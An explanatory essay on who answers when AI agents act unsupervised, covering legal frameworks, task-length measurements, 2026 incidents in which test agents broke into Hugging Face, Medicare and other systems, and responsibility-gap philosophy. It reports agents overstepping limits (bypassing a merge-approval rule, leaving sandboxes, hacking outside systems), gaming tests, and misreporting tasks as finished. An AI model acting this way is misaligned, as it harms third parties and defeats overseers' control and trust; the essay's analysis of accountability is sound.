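# Accountability for AI systems that do complex work without human supervision

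## What accountability means and what changes when AI works unsupervised

Accountability for AI systems concerns who must explain, answer for and bear the consequences of what they do. This matters more now with AI agents, which plan, decide and act over several steps towards a goal someone has given them, sometimes with nobody checking the steps. Lawyers, philosophers and regulators disagree about who should answer when this work goes wrong. Some think nobody can fairly be blamed. Others favour holding a human supervisor responsible, applying existing liability law, placing heavier duties on companies, or giving the AI system itself a legal status.

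There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and a working group of lawyers, academics and company representatives, identifies the features that matter for liability: autonomy, planning and decision-making, and the ability to act through tools. Tools are software the agent can call, such as a web search or a database update. Autonomy is the degree to which the system works without human intervention between instruction and outcome. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish between "goal autonomy", the choice of what to achieve, which the person keeps, and "solution autonomy", the choice of how to achieve it, which the agent receives.

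### One task from start to finish

The Singapore group discussed a real case. An agent had fixed a bug in a company's code. The head of engineering was supposed to authorise every merge (the adoption of changed code into the main version), but he was off work in another time zone. The agent met the approval requirement, found a way round it and pushed the fix into production, the live version of the software. IMDA gives only this last part of the story. With the usual earlier steps filled in, a task of this kind offers a person at least six chances to intervene:

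1. Someone at the company decides which systems the agent can reach and what it may do there. Withholding access to the live system would probably have prevented the episode.
2. An employee tells the agent to fix the bug. The employee could have asked for a proposed change only.
3. The agent splits the goal into sub-tasks: reproduce the fault, find the code responsible, write a change, test it, release it. A person could have read this plan and struck out the last item.
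4. The agent reads files, edits code and runs tests, changing its approach when a test fails. Anyone watching could have stopped it.
5. The agent reaches the merge rule, the one point at which the company insisted on a person. A deputy could have decided in the manager's place.
6. The agent takes the workaround. An alert at that moment could have brought an engineer to the keyboard. After that, people can only find the change and reverse it.

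Organisations generally supervise agents in one of three ways: a person approves each step before it takes effect, a person monitors the work and can stop it, or nobody checks the work until the end. The company in this case had chosen approval for the step it cared about most, but in practice nobody checked until the end. Other companies deliberately leave checking until the end. IMDA describes a firm whose agents buy goods and whose staff review the purchases once a week. As a safeguard, the firm has a contractual right to reverse any purchase within that week.

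Reed and colleagues warn that the people who approve an AI's suggestions may stop exercising judgement and rubber-stamp them. The Singapore group accepted that meaningful approval gets harder to sustain as agents work faster, and considered reserving it for the more significant decisions.

Monitoring need not involve many people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. That month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000. A second system examines the work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a person. Whether this counts as human monitoring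 depends on how much weight one gives those 50 cases.

### Accountability and its neighbours

Human oversight, accountability, liability and moral responsibility are different things, though people often confuse them in everyday speech. Human oversight means the arrangements by which a person can follow, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does, mostly before and during the work. Accountability mostly comes afterwards and requires an actor to explain its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it, and moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame. A firm can owe compensation for an accident that was nobody's fault, and a manager may have to explain to her board an error she could not have prevented. A company can also monitor its AI agents closely even if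 nobody is entitled to question it about what it saw.

This view of accountability comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. He was writing about the European Union and thought the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he therefore narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor owes an account. A forum can be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. It does not have to be the body that gave the actor the job, and courts usually are not.

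In an accountability relationship, the actor must first inform the forum about its conduct and, especially after a failure, explain and justify it. The forum can then ask about the facts or whether the conduct was legitimate, and it passes judgement. Finally, the actor may face consequences, although some scholars would call the relationship accountability even without this last stage. Bovens includes it because the possibility of consequences, even if nobody ever imposes them, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because an ombudsman who cannot fine anyone can still secure redress, and bad publicity can end a career.

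Neither transparency nor a general willingness to behave well meets the definition. Transparency gives a forum material to examine, but publishing records does not oblige anybody in particular to examine them. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, treats willingness to behave well as accountability in a different sense, a virtue of organisations or officials rather than a mechanism by which a forum can call them to account. A company that promises "accountable AI" may be promising only that it will behave well.

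Suppose we extend the Singapore case so that the bug fix sent wrong invoices to the company's customers. The company is the actor and a customer is the forum. The company has to explain what changed and why no one approved it. The customer can ask why an agent could release code while the approver was asleep, conclude that the company was careless, and then leave, demand a refund or sue. If the customer sues, a court becomes a second forum with stronger powers. Separately, inside the company, the employee who gave the instruction answers to the head of engineering, who answers to the board.

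The agent can help with the explanation by describing its steps and answering questions. But Reed and colleagues caution that a model's explanation of its reasoning can be plausible but false. Imposing consequences on the agent is also ineffective. IMDA starts from the position that agents are neither human nor legal persons, so nobody can meaningfully hold them accountable. The explanation therefore has to come from people who did not make the decision and may never have seen it being made.

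### The actors behind an agent

The company with the faulty invoices could also reasonably ask how much of this was its doing. IMDA distinguishes seven kinds of actor.

| Actor | What it controls | What lies outside its control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data and process, safety tests, built-in limits on output, stated uses | How others adapt, instruct and use the model |
| Tooling provider | How a tool works, who can access it, its security | When the agent calls the tool, and for what |
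| Platform provider | Terms of use, which models and applications it hosts, platform security | What agent others build there and how they use it |
| System provider | The agent's design: standing instructions, choice of tools, sequence of steps, features for human approval | How far the deployer relies on the agent; the quality of the deployer's data |
| Deployer | Choice of use, permissions, extra safeguards, oversight procedures | Design flaws; failures of outside tools |
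| User | The goal and limits in the prompt, watching the work, approving where asked | Design flaws; failures of outside tools |
| Third party | Very little, beyond challenging a decision or seeking a remedy | Every choice made along the chain |

One company may fill several of these roles, and the boundaries between them are rough. IMDA's annex adds those who supply or run "orchestration" software, which coordinates the steps of a workflow. Terms also vary between texts. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the firm that adapts a model and "user" for the organisation that uses it.

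Accountability depends on how knowledge is divided along the chain. The developer knows its model's failure modes but not what people will use it for, while the organisation using the agent knows the task but may not know the failure modes. Reed and colleagues conclude that no single actor has a complete picture. In the bug-fixing case, the open workaround could have come from the deployer's permissions, an approval feature that the system provider built badly, a tool with weak access controls, the way the developer trained the model to deal with obstacles, or some combination of these. The Singapore group disagreed about how much to expect of developers. Some members would hold them accountable only for general risks, because nobody can anticipate every use of a general-purpose model. Others replied that developers have the most control over how the model behaves.

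### How much work runs unattended

There seems to be no general count of how much work AI systems do unsupervised. The available evidence is indirect and comes mostly from software and AI research. Some of it measures how long a task an agent can finish, and some measures how much of its own work an AI company hands over to AI.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measurements of task length. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by the time a human would need, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,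 2026), appeared on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, so they deserve some caution.

The first-hand figures also need caution. METR's range of uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. By mid-2026 the test had too few long tasks to measure the newest models well, because only five of its 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (2026). The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating. The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models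 did worse on work that required judgement. For instance, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

AI agents seem less reliable in everyday work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI, and finds 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment. METR's 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, was 4 hours. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might finish up to ten times faster, but Naam finds a gap of 33-fold or more between the everyday figures and extrapolated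 benchmark figures. Both kinds of measurement are probably right about something, since agents can finish long tasks with clear specifications and still fail at short, messy ones. Even at an 80% success rate, one task in five goes wrong, and someone needs to be accountable for those failures.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Human review has since become the bottleneck there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development as a whole, up from less than 1% in February.

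In *AI is now building AI*, Raj explains that "leads" is a level on the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At this level, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. The 26% is therefore supervised work by definition, but the figure doesn't show whether the supervisor reads every change or glances at the result. Anthropic reports no full autonomy in any area it measured.

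METR spent August to October inside Anthropic and came away with a similar impression. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff told METR's researchers that research advances mainly with AI assistance, and that there are signs fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

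### What blame usually requires

People who blame someone for a harm usually assume that the person caused it, knew or should have known of the risk, and had some control over what happened. For the gravest blame, they also look for intention. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when someone seems to owe an answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for blame. Unsupervised AI work makes each condition harder to meet, some more than others.

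Causation is harder to prove when many things contributed to the harm. The wrong invoices were caused partly by the instruction, partly by the permissions and perhaps partly by the model's training, and nobody saw the steps as they happened. Some members of the Singapore group doubted that anyone could find a fault that lies in the quantity or quality of training data, because there is no faulty line of code to point to. Others thought this was an ordinary problem of proof, like those courts already handle when several parties were careless.

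People can be blamed for harm they didn't know about if they should have foreseen it, so the head of engineering's ignorance of what was happening that night doesn't rule out blame. In negligence law, it is generally enough that they could have foreseen the type of harm. IMDA gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. Its deployer might never have imagined the theft but could easily have foreseen financial loss. Some members went further and argued that because everybody knows agents behave unexpectedly, the unpredictability is itself foreseeable. That argument seems too quick, because nobody can tell from a general warning which precaution to take. The group also conceded that foreseeability would remain a problem unless someone could specify a type of harm.

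It is harder to establish who had control. Reed and colleagues adopt a principle from the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor that coherent accountability requires the same party to have both knowledge and control at the same time. The chain of actors separates the two, and once the agent was working at night, nobody at the company was exercising any control. But somebody had given the agent its access earlier, and IMDA notes that the degree of autonomy can be a design choice. On that view, a person can still deserve blame for how they set up the work, though not for the act that caused the harm. It is less clear how much blame they deserve if the set-up looked reasonable.

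Intention is the element of accountability that breaks down most when AI works unsupervised. When an agent does as instructed, the law can look to the intention of the person who gave the instruction. Here the employee intended the agent to fix a bug, but nobody intended to evade the merge rule. If a junior engineer had bypassed an absent manager, a disciplinary panel could have asked what he was thinking. The answer matters for wrongs that require a particular state of mind, though not for negligence.

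## Who answered when AI agents caused harm in 2026

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems while doing a test or a research task. Nobody who set those tasks seems to have wanted a break-in. The table covers four cases and their consequences as of early December.

| Case | Task | Who was supposed to be watching | Discovery and disclosure | Who accepted responsibility, and what they blamed | Consequence |
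|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July | Exploit software flaws in a cybersecurity test | OpenAI's security monitoring and on-call staff | Hugging Face found the intrusion and announced it on 16 July; OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended | OpenAI; it blamed unintended behaviour by its models and inadequate safeguards | No lawsuit from Hugging Face; OpenAI shut down the main model; open inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
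| OpenAI agent and Medicare, June | Research Australian medical spending | OpenAI, which noticed nothing at the time | OpenAI found it in August and told the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in | OpenAI, which apologised; it put the delay down to wanting more facts | Parliamentary hearing; no police investigation, no penalty |
| Anthropic models and three companies, from April | Cybersecurity tests | Unclear | Anthropic disclosed the intrusions on 30 July, at least three months after the first | Anthropic; it blamed misconfigured tests | Open FTC inquiry |
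| Meta model and another company | Cybersecurity test | Irregular, the outside company running the test | Meta disclosed it | Meta blamed a mistake by Irregular | None known |

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says that agents left the closed test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July, looking for answers to the test. The break-in did not improve their scores, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Of the problems the agents discussed with one another, 93% had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

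Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It announced that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack (Axios, *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026), but nobody had yet connected the attack with OpenAI. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring picked up odd activity by agents on its own network. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them. OpenAI learned that it was probably responsible when it found out that Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because of the break-in (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026).

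OpenAI quickly went public, a day later. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that it had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, neither of which they should have been able to do. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. They shut it down, fixed the problems they had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

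The decision of 27 June may not have looked careless at the time, because an agent probing a network during a hacking test could easily look like the test working as planned. The restart is harder to excuse, although OpenAI says the leaders handling that incident either did not know about the agents' messages or did not understand them. Reed and colleagues worry that knowledge and control will be split between companies in a chain. In this case OpenAI had both, but in different teams. The company is therefore fairly easy to hold to account, even though it is difficult to blame any one employee.

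OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and speaks of "dangerous actions that no human directed". Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but people did decide to leave one test running and to restart the others. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its explanation otherwise focuses on how the models cheated, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, and adopted one another's goals.

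Hugging Face, as the injured party, was the obvious body for OpenAI to answer to. On 25 July its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he had asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. TechSpot's *Hugging Face CEO isn't suing OpenAI* reports that he also wanted complete records of what the models had done, so that outside researchers would not have to rely on a company's summary. In the same period he told CBS that he feared the spread of attacks by agents whose creators are not accountable for them, Cyprus Mail reports. He has also said he has no plans to sue, which is in some tension with that fear because a lawsuit would have been one way to make a creator accountable. However, a company may have good commercial reasons for not suing OpenAI.

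Outsiders received OpenAI's own 37-page report and a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risk. The analysis is unusual and valuable, but OpenAI had asked for an examination of 7 to 13 July only, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The moments at which employees could have acted differently came earlier: the sighting in May, the decision of 27 June and the shutdown of 5 July. OpenAI is reviewing its own handling of those. Accountability is weak when the actor chooses what the forum may examine, however thorough the forum is within those limits.

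OpenAI's response did disrupt its own research. By 23 July it had shut down work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack, and two days later it stopped all training of the main model. It also delayed other training runs and rebuilt much of its test environment. OpenAI chose these measures itself and could presumably have chosen milder ones.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI discovered the Australian case while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face affair. By 12 August, its security team had recorded a break-in at the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending failed to get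 non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and nobody at the company noticed the break-in for almost two months.

OpenAI then waited another four weeks before telling Australia. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September, about a week before the government received formal notice. OpenAI sent the notice by email at 2.42 am to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. This barely met the requirement of Bovens' first stage that the actor inform the forum.

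Staff at Services Australia, the Australian government agency that runs Medicare, opened OpenAI's email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They took four more days to confirm the flaw, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email. A ministerial aide suggested advising the institute because "we will get asked when they were advised". Services Australia's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would make anything about the breach public without the other's consent.

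So Services Australia was both a forum and an actor. OpenAI owed the agency an explanation, and the agency owed one to the minister, parliament and the people whose health statistics it keeps. Services Australia wanted a say over what OpenAI made public, which shows how easily the two roles conflict, because an agency embarrassed by a breach has its own reasons to keep it quiet. The public heard about the break-in from the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, in late September. The internal messages came out only on 23 November, after a senator had asked for them.

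OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force on preventing further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October, Altman having declined to come. "We should have handled our responsibilities better," Kwon said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and promised that it would now notify those affected at once, even with partial information. That explanation is plausible, but it is less persuasive because OpenAI did not use the four weeks to find out whom to contact.

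The hearing comes closest of these episodes to accountability as Bovens describes it, because a named executive explained his company's conduct in public to people who could question him. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon admitted that OpenAI's response "was not good enough" and agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Kwon also advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites, which is probably sound advice but moves some of the burden onto the victims.

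The last stage, consequences, hardly happened. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current Australian law and that nobody expects OpenAI to face consequences. The federal police told the committee that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, though the government was the victim and could presumably have reported it. Albanese, who had earlier said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, described the hack as minor. Bovens would count weeks of bad headlines as a consequence of sorts, and OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for similar incidents. But a company that breaks no law by staying silent can decide for itself when it starts being held to account. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament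 that notifying victims was at their discretion, and that both said they would welcome a duty to do it.

Outsiders still have little information to check OpenAI's account of the damage. The company told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. But Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. The government commissioned a rapid review that might have resolved this discrepancy, but it published only the 18 recommendations and withheld the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

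The government accepted all 18, including one on mandatory reporting, and plans legislation for 2027. The parliamentary committee had already written to Albanese on 12 October, calling for independent experts to work inside the leading AI companies and report what they find, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Its final report followed with 46 recommendations. One would prevent regulators from penalising a company based on information it was required to report, although they could still investigate independently, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). This might lead companies to report sooner but make them harder to punish. The law firm also notes that none of the recommendations changes the law by itself.

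### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures are less detailed. Anthropic said that its Claude models had breached three companies since April during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the announcement to 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's, and attributes the breaches to misconfigured tests. Anthropic's head of safeguards later told the Australian committee that the company knew of no incidents involving that country's government websites. OpenAI's announcement may have encouraged Anthropic to look for breaches or to disclose them, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

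Of the three, only Meta has blamed another company. According to Cyprus Mail, Meta said that Irregular, an independent firm that runs cybersecurity evaluations for it, had misconfigured a test and accidentally given a model internet access, and that the model had hacked another company as a result. Irregular did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

If Meta is right, Irregular made the most important mistake on the day. But Meta trained the model and hired Irregular, and it could have asked how Irregular would keep the model off the internet. An outside tester also fits awkwardly into IMDA's list of actors, because it runs the agent as a deployer does, but for the developer's purposes. As far as anyone has said, the victim has no contract with either company, and it has to work out which one to question.

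### Questions in Washington

A US Senate subcommittee discussed the Hugging Face incident on 30 September. Its chair, the Republican Josh Hawley, argued that AI developers should face the same product liability as other manufacturers (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). METR's president, Chris Painter, said that agents often do too much work, too fast, for humans to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He asked for more public reporting of incidents.

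At the White House the day before, AI companies had signed a voluntary safety pledge that supporters called "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed it, saying companies could simply stop being morally bound. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

The FTC's inquiry has more force. The agency confirmed on the same day that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The FTC had taken early steps before OpenAI's July disclosure, so the break-in probably sped up the inquiry but did not cause it. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites a person with knowledge of the matter as saying that the FTC would send formal demands for information and seek testimony from top executives. National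 Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed* reports that the agency also plans to question METR researchers and that state attorneys general have opened formal probes of their own.

Formal demands would fix the main defect of the Hugging Face case, because the FTC would choose which period to examine. It can also ask companies for documents they would never volunteer. But the FTC would probably rely on a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, so it would ask whether a company exaggerated its safeguards or failed to contain a foreseeable danger. The answer might leave Hugging Face or Services Australia no better off.

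Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, has suggested that companies should be liable for harms their products cause. He reasoned that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. That works well for an agent that follows a harmful instruction, but OpenAI's agents did things nobody had told them to do. To cover that case, the argument must add that whoever runs a tool that can act this way has to keep it contained. Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, reached much the same conclusion at a panel in October: "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company" (Keith, 2026, *Panel*).

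By early December they had not got very far. No lawsuit, settlement or penalty over any of the four intrusions seems to have followed.

### Harm among several people

In all four intrusions, the victim could at least name a company to complain to. Responsibility was less clear in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study of agents that took requests from several people. The six agents had email accounts, chat access, lasting memory and wide control over their own virtual machines. Each had an owner, who configured it and could change its permissions. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

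In the first of the 11 case studies, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a fictional password secret, and later to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email. Under pressure, it offered to reset the whole account. She approved, and approved again when the agent checked with her. It then wiped its own email setup, which the owner had to reinstall by hand. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the provider's website.

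Nobody had quite chosen this outcome. The owner had given the agent the power to destroy its email setup but no tool for the smaller job, and the agent never asked him. The model's developer had trained it to help whoever was talking to it, or at least had not trained it well enough to tell an owner from a visitor. The researcher approved the reset twice, so she probably bears the largest share of the responsibility. But an ordinary visitor might not have known that the mailbox belonged to someone else.

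In other cases, it is clearer who is at fault. One researcher invented a deadline to get an agent to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the person asking, and then the text of nine. Another agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number, but when asked for the full email, it disclosed the number along with a bank account number and medical details. Outside a laboratory, the person who tricked the agent would be the first to blame, but the owner would still have to explain why a stranger could talk to an agent with access to private mail.

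Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not try to estimate how often failures occur. The system was at an early stage, and much of the private information was invented. People started most of the agents' actions, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents tended to ask for instructions even when told to work alone. The study is therefore better evidence about loosely supervised agents with careless permissions than about long unsupervised work.

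The study by Shapira and colleagues bears directly on the first stage of accountability, since several agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. An owner who passed such a report on to an injured third party would be giving a false account in good faith. The researchers also ask, without answering, whether responsibility for a leak lies with the person who requested the emails or with whoever built the agent without enough protection.

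## The claim that nobody can fairly be held responsible

OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, but it is hard to name an employee who deserves the blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that such cases were bound to become more common. He thought machines that learn would cause harm for which nobody could fairly be blamed, and that the usual ways of assigning responsibility would not help.

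### Matthias' argument

Laid out premise by premise, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets that condition. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it is in control and answers for the results. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer answers.
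3. A machine that keeps learning after delivery changes its own rules in response to its surroundings. No manual can list what it will do, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control it in the particular case.
4. The machine itself is not a fitting target of blame.
5. So there are harms for which nobody is responsible, and there will be more of them, because society will not give up machines this useful.

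Matthias hardly argues for the fourth premise. He attributes the faulty behaviour to the machine and says that the gap concerns the human side.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which he supports with an example of two Mars rovers. A technician steers the first from Earth, by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost, as it does with other accidents. The second rover steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult parts. It also falls into a hole. The technician gave no command, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gathered on Mars.

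Matthias makes the same point about lifts that adapt to the traffic in a building. Suppose one strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but Matthias thinks a statistical assurance is no answer to someone harmed by a particular error. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and a better programmer could not have removed them.

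The premise fits today's AI agents imperfectly. Most run on a model that finished training before it was deployed, so unlike the lift, they do not modify themselves while working. But they are still hard to predict, because how they pursue a goal depends on files, web pages and error messages that nobody listed in advance. Matthias' remarks on software agents fit them better. He noted that an agent works out of its creator's sight, so the creator may learn of a fault only much later. OpenAI, for example, took almost two months to notice the break-in at the Medicare portal.

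Matthias also deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes his conclusion broader than his premises support. Legal liability does not always require fault, so a victim can still be compensated even when nobody can fairly be blamed.

### Weapons and the wish to punish

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. In the central passage, quoted in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher 2017), he argues that the more autonomous a weapon becomes, the less we can properly blame its designers or the officer who ordered its use. He adds that we cannot hold the machine responsible either, because we cannot punish it. If we insisted that officers take the blame, we would sometimes hold them "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control". Sparrow fills in the premise that Matthias skipped, but his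 argument depends on the idea that being responsible requires being punishable.

Sparrow saw the gap as a reason to keep such weapons out of war for the foreseeable future, while Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines. They probably disagree more about how much we need these machines than about responsibility.

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher, a legal scholar at the University of Galway, argues that people who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves punishment, and that many philosophers think they are right to do so. Robots will cause a growing share of harm, but they are unlikely to meet the conditions for deserving punishment. People will therefore want to punish someone and find nobody who deserves it, which Danaher calls the retribution gap. The obvious danger is that they will punish someone who doesn't deserve it.

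*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) replies that the intuitions behind the wish to punish do not deserve the authority Danaher's argument gives them. That may be right, but the wish would remain, and people could still find a scapegoat. Danaher's later paper, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some gaps are welcome, because when every option wrongs somebody, it may be a relief if no person has to carry the blame for choosing. This seems more relevant to a hospital rationing beds than to office work that simply went wrong.

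### Four gaps in one night's work

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias described one of at least four problems. An invented case can illustrate all four. A council's benefits office tells an agent to review 400 housing benefit claims overnight and send out the letters. The agent counts a tenant's one-off insurance payout as income, stops her payments, and sends her a letter that nobody at the office has read.

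**Culpability** is blame for wrongdoing, and it requires intention, knowledge or control. The clerk who set the task had used the agent for months without trouble. The supplier had tested it on thousands of claims, though never on one like the tenant's. If both took reasonable care, both have a legitimate excuse. Nobody is then at fault for the loss of her benefit, which is the gap Matthias had in mind.

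**Moral accountability** is the ordinary duty to explain oneself to other people, whether or not they want to blame someone. When the tenant calls to ask why her money has stopped, the clerk can read her the letter but cannot say why the agent treated the payout as income. The clerk may not be able to explain it even to herself. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider this a separate loss, because people make sense of their own work partly by answering such questions.

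**Public accountability** is the same duty when a public body owes it to a public forum. For example, a committee of councillors might ask the head of benefits how the office decides what counts as income. A caseworker used to decide this, and the councillors could have called her in. Now the decision depends on settings that a private supplier chose. The supplier may refuse to disclose them, and the councillors cannot question its staff.

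**Active responsibility** concerns what people should do before anything goes wrong. The manager who bought the agent wanted to clear a backlog and believed that checking its effect on tenants was the supplier's job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would call that a gap in "obligation". If she had known the job was hers but lacked the training or nerve to slow the project down, they would call that a gap in "virtue".

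The active responsibility gap exists even on nights when every letter is correct, while the other three become visible only when somebody complains. An error can also be fully explained without anybody being to blame for it, and a manager who was obviously careless may be unable to explain anything.

### The problem of many hands

All four gaps can arise without a learning machine. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and large companies produced them long before AI, through what the political theorist Dennis Thompson in 1980 called the problem of many hands. So many people each contribute a small part that none seems responsible for the whole. A crash involving a partly automated car might be traced to the driver, the carmaker, two software firms, other drivers whose trips supplied the data, the body that set the standards and the agency that issued the driving licence.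 In public administration, a wrong entry can pass between several agencies, each adding something, until the citizen no longer knows whom to ask for a correction.

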